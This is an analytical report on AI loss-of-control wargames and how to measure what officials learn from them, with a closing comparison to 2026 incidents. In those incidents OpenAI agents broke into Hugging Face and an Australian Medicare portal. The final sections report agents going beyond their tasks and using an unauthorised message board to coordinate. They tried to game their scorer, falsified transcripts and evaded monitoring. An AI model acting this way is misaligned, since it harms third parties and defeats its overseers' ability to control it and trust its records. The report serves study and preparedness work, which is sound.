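The reply to the critics is that governments already compete over AI, and a safety plan that assumes otherwise will fail when it reaches them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes an account of private conversations with senior members of the Biden administration, in which officials weighed every risk with the aim of stopping China from getting ahead in AI. They didn't need an exercise to think this way. A critic could answer that they had picked up the race story somewhere else, but their belief would constrain policy even if it were mistaken, because they were in charge.

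In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. A country might attack a rival's AI facilities because it fears a weapon that is technically impossible. An exercise that left out such fears would miss a real path to war, and one that made the weapon seem likely might strengthen those fears.

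Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that an AI agreement would be hard to verify because military and civilian AI can be almost identical. Inspectors can identify much of the equipment for making nuclear weapons because it has few other uses, but checking compliance with an AI agreement would mean looking deeply into a country's military and economic secrets. Even if Washington and Beijing both wanted to ban a dangerous kind of training, each might refuse the inspections needed to prove its own compliance. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to set standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable. A player who has never had to consider what Beijing would refuse to reveal could easily recommend a treaty that neither side would sign.

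Rivalry can also cause loss of control. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that companies are already visibly doing so. This is the best reason to include rivals in an exercise about rogue AI, but such an exercise needs a different script from Robot Insurgency, which leaves out the cause of the escape. A scenario based on Brundage's argument would show players a developer dropping a safety test because a competitor was about to release its model. The competitor could be another company in the same country, which would also address Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about where the race is taking place.

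The collection also suggests that RAND has no single position on the race. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster, more transparent race could be safer than a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, while Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a country escape nuclear retaliation. He is more worried about individuals and small groups gaining weapons of mass destruction, and about campaigns that undermine social cohesion. Most of the debate concerns international security, as the commission required, but the collection as a whole doesn't support the conclusion that beating China solves the problem.

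Officials also act on what falls within their duties. A defence secretary can't order a company to retrain a model, but can strengthen military networks or arrange a hotline with Beijing. Explaining loss of control through its effects on other states gives the secretary something to do. The paper that compares national competition to a pentathlon (RAND, 2026) takes this approach, arguing that AI's value to a country depends on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse.

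This is a good reason to discuss foreign governments with people who handle foreign policy, but it also shows that a cabinet-level security meeting will tend to neglect whether the developer can still shut its system down, because asking may be nobody's job. RAND's Predd and colleagues argue that meaningful human agency and stability among competitors depend on each other. Officials who discuss only stability would therefore address only half the problem, as would engineers who discuss only control.

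### Recording rivalry or creating it?

Participants in an exercise may bring up state rivalry because they already expect it, for instance from their real jobs, in which case the exercise records a view they would have expressed anyway. The exercise creates the rivalry if they bring it up because of the briefing, their assigned posts or the options they are given. Most exercises probably do some of both. A retired deputy secretary may arrive with firm views about China, and the script may then make those views more prominent than they would otherwise have been.

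The published reports don't let readers separate these influences, because no two exercises differ in only one respect. The European exercises differ from Robot Insurgency in the attacker, the countries, the posts and the kind of AI. Robot Insurgency seems to offer a better comparison because the same people meet twice, but the emergency also gets much worse between the meetings. Participants may want China's help because the attacker is an AI, because the damage is global, or both.

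RAND's analysts choose which issues to call "key", so China's place at the top of the Robot Insurgency list reflects their judgment as well as the discussion. RAND has also published accounts of only a small share of its sessions, and the others might show more or less rivalry between states.

The three CSIS cyber games come closest to comparing suspects, because each used a cabinet-level committee and named a different country as the suspect. Players used the word "kinetic", meaning physical military force, 20 times in the Iran game, six times in the China game and twice in the Russia game. The attacks also differed in severity and attribution, so these counts can't show whether officials are readier to bomb a weaker country. The Iranian attack breached the Hoover Dam and killed thousands, and intelligence agencies were highly confident about who did it. The Russian attack caused a few indirect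 deaths, and the agencies hadn't reached a judgment. Harding acknowledges the problem and wants to run more games that vary the death toll, the attribution and the opponent's strength separately.

### Changing only the suspect

The same approach would work for AI. A suitable crisis would be the cyberattack from the first Robot Insurgency meeting. Every group would receive the same damage report, posts, response options and time. Only the paragraph about the likely source would change:

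- A Chinese military unit is directing the agents.
- The agents belong to a Chinese company that has lost control of them.
- The agents belong to an American company that has lost control of them.
- Investigators have no suspect.

Every version of the briefing that names a suspect should state the same confidence, say 70 percent. Organisers would assign groups to versions at random, so that the China specialists didn't all get the same version. In a crisis wargame published by the Hoover Institution, facilitators run most of the session from a script to standardise the players' experience. An AI exercise could do the same, since a facilitator who asked about Taiwan in only one session would spoil the comparison. The damage should be serious but not overwhelming. The designers in The Cipher Brief warn that a catastrophic attack makes the decision too simple, because players simply retaliate.

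Participants should write down their first question and first recommendation before anyone speaks, to record what each person thought before the discussion. Observers could then record how long the group spends discussing foreign governments, whether it recommends military action and when it first asks to speak to the developer. The person scoring the written answers shouldn't know which version of the exercise a group received, so someone else should first remove any words that reveal it.

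The two versions with runaway company agents would be the most revealing. In both, the attack is an accident and the AI behaves identically, so only the developer's nationality differs. Some difference in response would be sensible, because Washington can send inspectors to an American company but has to ask Beijing about a Chinese one. But if groups prepared to retaliate against China for an accident and treated the same accident at home as an engineering problem, they would have turned loss of control into a contest between states.

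The version without a suspect tests what participants assume by default. If most of them wrote "Was it China?" before the discussion began, they would have brought that concern with them, since the briefing gave them no reason to single China out. If China came up only when the briefing named it, the script would be the better explanation. If groups wrote little about China at first and then talked about little else, that would suggest the discussion caused the focus, perhaps because one confident person had steered it.

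Ten groups per version would mean 40 sessions, fewer than RAND completed in the year to October 2025 by Girven's count. Researchers could still detect only large effects, because people in the same group influence one another, so each group counts roughly as one observation. Suppose eight of ten groups recommended military action against the Chinese military unit and three of ten did so after the American accident. If the suspect made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time.

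A follow-up could keep the American company as the suspect but replace some of the defence and diplomatic roles with the company's chief executive, its head of safety and a regulator. If groups with these roles called the developer sooner and spent less time on China, organisers could easily correct the balance by changing the roles, without dismissing China's importance.

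## Do participants come away understanding loss of control better?

An exercise meant to explain AI risk to officials has to leave them with a better understanding of loss of control. Changing the suspect in the briefing would show how that affects groups' decisions, but not whether participants understood loss of control any better afterwards. Participants can leave worried and praise the event without having learned anything true about AI systems.

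### What better understanding would be

An official who understands loss of control should be able to spot its warning signs in an ordinary document. Suppose a company memo describes an AI agent that often gets dates wrong, and that kept its passwords after finishing a task and used them again two days later. The reused passwords may be an early sign that the agent is acting outside its instructions, while the wrong dates are an ordinary fault.

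A fair test has to mix warning signs of loss of control with ordinary faults. For example, researchers could give participants ten short memos, four with a warning sign and six with only ordinary faults. A frightened participant might flag all ten and so catch all four warning signs, but a minister couldn't use that person's advice. Someone who flags five memos, including the right four, understands much more, but both would get full marks if the test counted only the warning signs they caught.

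Officials should also know what a developer can and can't stop, which depends largely on where the AI is running.

| Where the AI is running | What the developer can do | What the developer can't do |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own computers | Switch it off | Undo what it has already done |
| With a customer who reaches it over the internet | Cut off the customer's access | Stop ordinary programs the AI left on the customer's machines |
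| On a stranger's computer, from published weights | Warn people and offer a safer version | Recall the copies |
| On an unknown server, as an unauthorised copy | Help investigators recognise it | Switch it off directly |

An official who knows this will ask where the system is running before demanding its shutdown. Questions about this are also the easiest to mark, because engineers can agree on most of the answers beforehand.

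Probability estimates are harder to score, since nobody knows the true chance of a serious loss of control. But researchers can check whether a person's estimates are consistent. In the Robot Insurgency story, AI agents have to escape, spread around the world, gain control of machines and then attack. If each step has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 6 percent. A participant who gives the full story 20 percent and an escape of any kind 10 percent has made a mistake, because the full story includes an escape.

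Researchers can also ask participants to estimate the chance that a particular model tried to get around a restriction in a test a laboratory has already run, when the researchers know the result and the participants don't. Each estimate gets a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 if the model tried and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Somebody who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the model tried and 0.81 if it didn't. If a session merely made people more fearful, all their estimates would rise, so their scores would improve for the models that misbehaved and get worse for the rest.

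### Alarm, enjoyment and memory

In RAND's 1995 exercise on information warfare, participants almost always came to see the threat as more serious. Their understanding improved only if they had underestimated the threat before. A survey that asks people how concerned they are can't show whether an exercise corrected their judgment or just frightened them.

A story can change policy whether or not it improves understanding. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) retells an account that Richard Preston's novel about biological terrorism, *The Cobra Event*, affected President Clinton more than anything he had heard from official sources. The White House also ran a wargame on the subject in March 1998. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting that April and then asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget. He had also asked intelligence experts whether the book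 was credible, and it is this step that could turn alarm into understanding. An official who leaves an AI exercise worried could likewise ask engineers which parts of the scenario they find credible.

Participants' enjoyment of an exercise is also weak evidence that they learned from it. *Wargaming Preferences* (Rosen and Kerr, 2024) found that students who played War at Sea at the US Naval War College considered wargaming a valuable way to learn. It opens by claiming that educational wargames lead to deeper and longer-lasting learning, but its own evidence is about what students thought of the game. If officials ask RAND for another session, that shows only that they thought the first one was worth their time.

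A participant who can retell the story a year later hasn't necessarily learned anything, although memory is the most tempting substitute for a test of understanding. Perla and McGrady describe an experiment in which students read about how George Washington became the first US president. One version gave only the facts, and the other created suspense about whether he would be elected. Students who had read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that Washington was the first president, although they knew that he was. Perla and McGrady admit that this doesn't prove much. Still, if a story can make people briefly hesitate over a fact they know well, it may have more effect on participants' beliefs about rogue AI, where they have few settled facts to rely on.

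### What after-action reports leave out

An after-action report records what people said during the exercise. To find out how participants' beliefs changed, researchers would also have to know what they believed when they arrived, and preferably some months later. For example, a Robot Insurgency player who asks for a way to capture and study copies of the agents may have got the idea from the briefing, another player, or ten years of work on computer security.

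Girven describes the data from RAND's runs as "the discussions, decisions, and moments of hesitation" that show how people cope with deep uncertainty. These are useful records of how people think under pressure. He also writes that the runs produce signals about how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. But measuring quality requires defining a good decision in advance, which his account doesn't do. It would be very hard to agree on a definition when people disagree about whether to race China or negotiate with it. A standard for understanding is easier to write because it can rest on facts about AI systems rather than on policy views.

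### An argument from 1964

In 1964, RAND staff Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about whether crisis games teach or mislead, sending one another drafts through RAND's internal mail. Levine thought the issues were still relevant 27 years later and had RAND publish the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

Besides warning that players may mistake a plausible story for a probable one, Levine argued that games combine "ersatz history" with "ersatz people". The events depart from anything that has happened, and the players aren't like the people they imitate, so the game may not even be a good source of ideas to investigate. He also feared that people would cite the results as evidence when they had no such value.

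Schelling defended crisis games, and his definition of a game suggests he expected participants to learn from misunderstandings between teams. If two teams don't know each other's plans, each can discover that the other read its move quite differently from how it was meant, a surprise that no briefing by its own side can supply. Jones's advice to start from current newspapers partly addresses the complaint about ersatz history.

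The Day After AGI format follows Jones rather than Schelling. The human roles are less ersatz when, for example, a former deputy secretary plays a deputy secretary. But the AI is still the most ersatz character, whether a scriptwriter decides what it does or a person plays it. Levine's objections therefore apply more strongly to these exercises than they did to a game between two teams of experienced diplomats.

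The games of that period also suited their subject unusually well. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a post on a policy-gaming blog, points out that a Cold War crisis had two main adversaries whose interaction mattered far more than what anyone else did. The stakes were high and time was short, so the most senior leaders would have made the decisions themselves. The stakes are also high in a loss of control crisis, but engineers on a night shift may make the first decisions. A minister who rehearses only the cabinet meeting is preparing for a stage when many options may already be gone.

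### Why a wrong lesson can stick

Perla and McGrady, two analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, think games change people more than books or films do because players have to act. Readers believe a story for a moment and then sort fact from fiction, but players can't step back so easily because they must treat the story as real to play their part, and they feel responsible for what follows. Perla and McGrady draw this explanation from literary theory and neuroscience and present it as an idea to explore, so it is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it.

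If they are right, the longer AI games, in which players live with the results of their own decisions, should affect them more than a two-hour script does. Any false lesson players take from these games should also be harder to correct.

The historical record of games as preparation is mixed. Perla and McGrady credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war. They also describe a July 2004 game that did not seem to help the Federal Emergency Management Agency respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year. Neither case has a comparison group, so the agency might have done even worse without the game. The Navy's repeated games also gave officers many chances to notice their mistakes, while most officials will probably attend only one AI exercise.

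### Dark Winter and the number that was too high

Dark Winter illustrates how one assumption can distort what senior people learn. On 22 and 23 June 2001, a Johns Hopkins centre for biodefence and the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran the game, which simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. The players included former governors and senior public health leaders, and former senator Sam Nunn played the president.

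The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each person infected three others. Perla and McGrady consider the designers' figure far too high because it made the outbreak practically unstoppable. The designers knew the choice was risky, and later wrote that too low a rate might create false assumptions and too high a rate would cause excessive concern.

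Nunn later told Congress he had learned from the game that public health was now a national security issue and that the country was unprepared. He described three simulated weeks of "shock, stress, and horror". Critics said the exercise had overstated the danger and presented a biological attack as an apocalypse. Designers of other exercises then applied some of the same assumptions to other diseases, so any error spread well beyond the original players.

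Nunn's conclusion may still have been right, because a country can be badly prepared for smallpox whether each case infects three people or ten. But the rate matters a great deal when deciding what to buy, because contact tracing might contain the slower outbreak, while the faster one could overwhelm public health workers. The players probably learned that preparation was poor more reliably than they learned how to improve it.

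Designers of AI scenarios make the same kind of choice when they decide how fast agents spread and how many machines they can seize. Critics can check a smallpox transmission rate against past outbreaks, but nobody has a comparable record of agents taking over the world's factories, so an exaggerated figure could go uncorrected for much longer.

Perla and McGrady suggest that Dark Winter could have kept its emotional force without the exaggeration by using one or two unexplained cases and letting the players imagine what might come next. An AI exercise could likewise begin with a single copy of a model on a server where nobody had put it. This would probably keep the players uneasy for two hours, and it would direct their attention to the warning signs.

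### Bosses, sponsors and senior players

A designer may know what kind of game would teach people best and still be unable to run that game. Downes-Martin (2014), in *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, warns that the game director's superiors, the sponsor and the most senior players can all damage a national security game. They often try to influence the design, sometimes while the game is under way. Downes-Martin argues that the director has to manage them from the first design to the final report.

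No government department commissions RAND's AGI sessions, so none can ask for a story that suits it. But senior players can still sway a group of 12. If a former deputy secretary says early on that the attacker must be China, a junior analyst with a better idea may keep quiet, and the notetaker will record that the group worried about China. The analyst may also come to believe it. Participants therefore need to answer any test of understanding alone and in writing, and people who didn't run the session should mark the answers.

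### An experiment with 115 teams

Crisis games can produce stronger evidence when researchers design them as experiments. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used an unusually large game to study whether cyber weapons make nuclear war more likely. The 580 players formed 115 teams, most of four to six people, and played at places including Stanford, the Naval War College, Norway and Argentina.

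Each team played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four versions of the game. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the neighbour's nuclear command system. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group had both the weapon and this vulnerability, and a control group had neither. Teams chose from 16 actions and wrote a plan, first for a territorial crisis and then for an invasion with a threat of nuclear attack. As in RAND's short format, nobody played the opponent, and the second part didn't depend on what a team had done in the first.

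| Version | Nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Schneider and colleagues found that overconfidence was a greater problem than fear. Many strategists had worried that a vulnerable country would strike first because it feared losing control of its missiles. Teams with the weapon were bolder, and many paired it with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means. Each version had fewer than 30 teams on average, so the gap in nuclear use between 21 and 11 percent could easily be chance. The pattern across alerts, plans and surveys is more convincing than any one percentage.

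The handouts described the cyber weapon and the weakness in almost the same uncertain language, yet players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness. In the second crisis, just over 30 percent of the teams that had no such weapon included one in their plans anyway. They arrived with a belief about cyber weapons, and nothing in the game corrected it because nobody ruled on whether the attack worked. Participants in a Day After session who assume that a company can always shut down its AI could likewise leave still believing it.

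Some teams tried to protect their nuclear deterrent by giving launch authority to lower commanders or by automating the launch. Schneider and colleagues found this alarming because it raises the risk of accidental war. The teams that automated the launch handed control to a machine to feel safer, and because nobody ruled on outcomes, they never saw the machine make a mistake. A facilitator could have used this to teach players about loss of control by adding a false alarm in the next turn.

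After each crisis, the players explained their choices in surveys. Their answers are good evidence of what they decided and why. To show learning, the researchers would have needed to test what players knew and compare the results with those of people who hadn't played.

### False lessons from a two-turn script

In Robot Insurgency, participants learn one week into the story that AI agents carried out the attack. The designers needed to reveal this quickly because the session lasts two hours. A player could easily come away thinking that a loss of control becomes apparent within a week.

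That memory could mislead advisers in a real crisis. Suppose they start with a 30 percent chance that a rogue AI is responsible, and a week passes without anyone finding evidence of one. If they believe investigators would find such evidence within a week nine times out of ten, they should lower the chance to about 4 percent. If investigators would really find it only one time in five, the chance should be about 26 percent. Advisers who had learned the false lesson would all but rule out a rogue AI, even if one was responsible, and turn to the human suspects, probably starting with China.

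Participants may also conclude that officials will recognise a loss of control when it happens, because in the exercise 26 people are already dead before the first meeting starts. Those who leave thinking that little can be done may see no point in acting on an early warning. Players who outwit a person playing the AI in a longer game may make the opposite mistake and overestimate what can be done about a real loss of control.

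Perla and McGrady use the term "sanitary fantasy" for a story in which nothing goes embarrassingly wrong on one's own side and nobody misbehaves. Their example is a game about the Iraq war that leaves out the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Such omissions are harder to notice than a wrong number. An AI scenario might leave out an executive who hides a failed safety test, or an official who withholds a report because the government has just praised the company. The European exercises came closer to including such misconduct than Robot Insurgency, which gives players no reason to suspect that someone on their own side knew about the problem.

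A good debriefing could prevent some of this. The facilitator could spend the last ten minutes explaining which parts of the script reflect evidence and which are there for convenience, starting with the one-week reveal. Ten minutes of explanation may not undo the effect of two hours of play, particularly if Perla and McGrady are right about how deeply games affect people, but designers could test whether it does.

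### A study of 34 sessions

A suitable study would randomly assign groups of officials either to play the exercise or to spend the same two hours in a seminar with the same expert and the same facts about AI. If the seminar groups did nothing instead, researchers would credit the exercise with whatever people learned from the briefing. Everyone would then work through the memos alone, and do the same with new memos three months later.

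Random assignment makes the exercise and seminar groups similar at the start, on average, so the researchers could skip the initial test. A test about warning signs would show participants what to look for. Without it, the study could compare the exercise with the seminar but couldn't measure how much each participant's understanding had changed.

Suppose 30 percent of the seminar participants identify a given warning sign, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 50 percent among those who played. They accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference of this size. The number of people they need in each arm is

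[1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 93.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk, the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance, and 0.4 is the average of the two proportions.

This treats every participant as independent, which members of the same group aren't. If one player in a group points out the reused passwords, all 12 may notice them in the test. The intraclass correlation measures this. It is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between groups. At 0, members of a group are no more alike than strangers, and at 1 they all give the same answer. The required number rises by a factor of

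1 + (group size − 1) × intraclass correlation.

With groups of 12 and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. Each arm then needs about 195 people, or 17 sessions, for a total of 34 sessions. If the correlation were 0.2, each arm would need 25 sessions.

Some participants won't answer the follow-up questions three months later. If a quarter of each group drops out, leaving nine people, 19 sessions per arm would be enough. People in the same group tend to give similar answers, so losing a quarter of them loses less than a quarter of the information. Detecting a smaller benefit, such as a rise from 30 to 40 percent, would take 63 sessions per arm.

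RAND could easily run 34 sessions, since it had completed 52 runs by October 2025. But those runs covered nine scenarios, an average of about six runs each, and the study would need 17 runs of one unchanged script as well as 17 seminars. RAND would have to stop improving the story between runs, and about 400 officials would have to accept being randomly assigned to the exercise or the seminar.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival power had built AI into its national security system, and found no observable effect on players' strategy. This experiment also studied decisions rather than understanding, but it shows that organisers can persuade busy professionals to accept random assignment in a game about AI.

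With 17 more sessions, the researchers could add a third group whose script starts inside a laboratory a month before the attack. If this group spotted warning signs much better than the group that started with the deaths in Los Angeles, then where the story starts would matter more than whether people play it.

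## How do the scenarios compare with the AI incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that its AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and another agent got into an Australian government website. Officials can now compare the scenarios they rehearsed with two real cases.

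### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI released on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
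| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system, repairs it and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
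| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. The outside investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

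The outside investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but readers must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how it handled the incident. The investigators spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also pointed out, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this affected some drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

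### Ninety-two days to reach the prime minister

The Australian case began on 19 June, Australian time, while an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and copied non-public statistics and internal files. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent obtained personal information.

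Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after that.

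OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later. The email was about a "security vulnerability", so they checked whether the vulnerability was real, as they would with any other tip. OpenAI also wrote that one of its models had found and used the vulnerability, which should have concerned the government much more than the vulnerability did.

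If a law had required OpenAI to notify the government within 48 hours of discovering the breach, the prime minister's office would still have waited 65 days to hear of it, because OpenAI took 54 days to discover it. If OpenAI had also caught the agent immediately, the wait would have been 11 days, nine of them inside the government. A reporting deadline therefore helps most if companies watch their agents closely and governments know what to do with the report.

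OpenAI's own account of one case suggests that faster detection is possible. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about another instance of unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

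The Medicare breach might have stayed hidden much longer without the July attack on Hugging Face. An agent that copies statistics and leaves everything working gives its victim little reason to investigate. OpenAI found the breach during a wider review of its agents' activity, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the company began this review partly because of the Hugging Face attack.

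### Compared with Robot Insurgency

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which an unknown attacker turns out to be a rogue AI, is the obvious comparison.

| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 26 deaths in Los Angeles, with disruption worldwide | Stolen credentials, code and limited private data | Copied statistics and internal files |
| Time to attribution | A week between the two meetings | Nine days from the start of the attack | 54 days |
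| Who made the attribution | The scenario's briefers | OpenAI, with evidence from Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Motive | Unknown | To pass a test | To complete a research task |
| Spread | Networks and factories around the world | Hugging Face, OpenAI's own research systems and a few outside accounts | One portal, with separate access to other government sites |
| Who could stop it | Perhaps nobody | Hugging Face on its own systems, and OpenAI by shutting down the model | OpenAI, but it didn't notice at the time |

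The difference in harm is enormous, and it affects almost everything else. The Hugging Face incident in mid-July did not require a cabinet meeting, and the company's security staff made the important decisions. The times to attribution look similar partly by coincidence. The two-hour format set the scenario's timetable, while OpenAI began the investigation that led to Hugging Face only after an alert on its own systems.

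The order of discovery was also different. In the scenario, the players spend their first meeting not knowing whether the attacker is an AI, and they never learn who built it. In the real attack, Hugging Face had already detected an AI agent when it disclosed the incident, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was or whether a person had directed it. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. The two companies then found other matching evidence. An intelligence agency might have taken much longer to connect the attack to OpenAI, because OpenAI held half the evidence.

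The agents' motive was very narrow. OpenAI at first thought they wanted the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many of their tasks were impossible, so they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concluded that none of this improved their score.

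Robot Insurgency players wanted to understand a rogue AI's psychology, partly so that someone could communicate with it. In July, investigators learned the agents' motive by reading their recorded reasoning, which OpenAI had. Some agents recognised that attacking an outside company was beyond their task but took part anyway. A diplomat probably could not have offered them anything, though an engineer could have removed the impossible tasks once someone had found out that they were the problem.

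METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. It also relied heavily on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, to analyse the rest. One Robot Insurgency group had worried that rogue agents might compromise communications. The July incident suggests they might also alter the records investigators need.

### Was this a loss of control?

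The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's wishes, and for a while OpenAI couldn't reliably stop them, so the episode met both parts of the definition of loss of control. OpenAI repaired its system on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents were using the internet without permission again.

OpenAI could stop the models once it understood what was happening, because they were running on its own computers. It began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day an alert started its investigation, although it found and shut down one more version from the same family of models on 29 July. The July breach was therefore a real but temporary loss of control, and it lasted as long as it did in large part because OpenAI did not know about it. In Robot Insurgency, the agents have spread so far that the players may be unable to stop them even though they know about them.

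OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If someone ran such a model on their own hardware, its developer couldn't switch it off. An incident involving it could be closer to the second turn of the European exercises, in which criminals had an open-weight model that nobody could withdraw. It still wouldn't resemble Robot Insurgency unless the agents could also keep themselves running and control machines in the physical world.

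### What the exercises anticipated

Attribution was the most important question in the Robot Insurgency sessions, and it mattered in July too. Until 20 July, Hugging Face was investigating an attacker while that attacker's developer, as a worried customer, was asking Hugging Face about the attack. The exercises correctly showed that victims may not know who they are dealing with, but they were less useful for learning how to find out, because players mostly looked to the government for better attribution.

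The European exercises gave officials a more accurate idea of how much they would depend on a developer for information. Services Australia, for example, learned of the breach from the company whose agent had committed it. METR's investigators also needed OpenAI's permission, staff and data.

The European sessions and RAND's work on emergency preparedness had both found that there was no threshold for treating AI misbehaviour as an emergency. OpenAI ran into this problem on 27 June. Its on-call staff had traced suspicious activity to a test and knew that agents were using an internal system as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the outage in July then didn't understand why the agents' messages mattered. In the exercises, ministers faced this confusion, but in 2026 engineers at a company were the first to face it.

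### What they missed

Robot Insurgency players never see the kind of ordinary failures that came before the 2026 attack. One was a badly designed test. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Another was that training reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the main model. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the report, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

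The April 2025 exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology came closer, because it opened with a possible loss of control at a laboratory. But its players had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's staff on 27 June had direct evidence of what the agents were doing and still had to decide how much it mattered. An official who had been through either exercise would probably have known to ask who was behind an attack, but might not have known to ask whether a company's test contained impossible tasks or who had authority to stop it.

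The Robot Insurgency script also omits late disclosure. Players receive a briefing at the start of each turn, so they always know that something has gone wrong. Australian ministers had no such briefing for three months. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of an Australian news report, adds that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. Services Australia received the company's email about a week later.

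Officials who had learned to associate rogue AI with civilian deaths would also have had little reason to recognise it in a vulnerability report about health statistics.

### How officials described the incidents

Prime minister Anthony Albanese treated the Medicare breach mainly as a company's failure. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, he told reporters that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" and criticised OpenAI for taking "way too long" to tell the government. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepts much of this criticism and apologises for the access and the company's response.

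The government also used the language of cybersecurity. In its *Terms of Reference*, the prime minister's department, PM&C, named its review after an "AI-driven cyber incident", and the review team included the country's cybersecurity coordinator and signals intelligence agency as well as its AI Safety Institute. This language was reasonable for a break-in, but it risks directing attention to weaknesses in the portal, when the more unusual problem was an agent that treated a refusal as an obstacle.

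On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government will create a regulator and require companies to report hacks by their AI. But the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, so outsiders can't judge whether the remedies match what went wrong.

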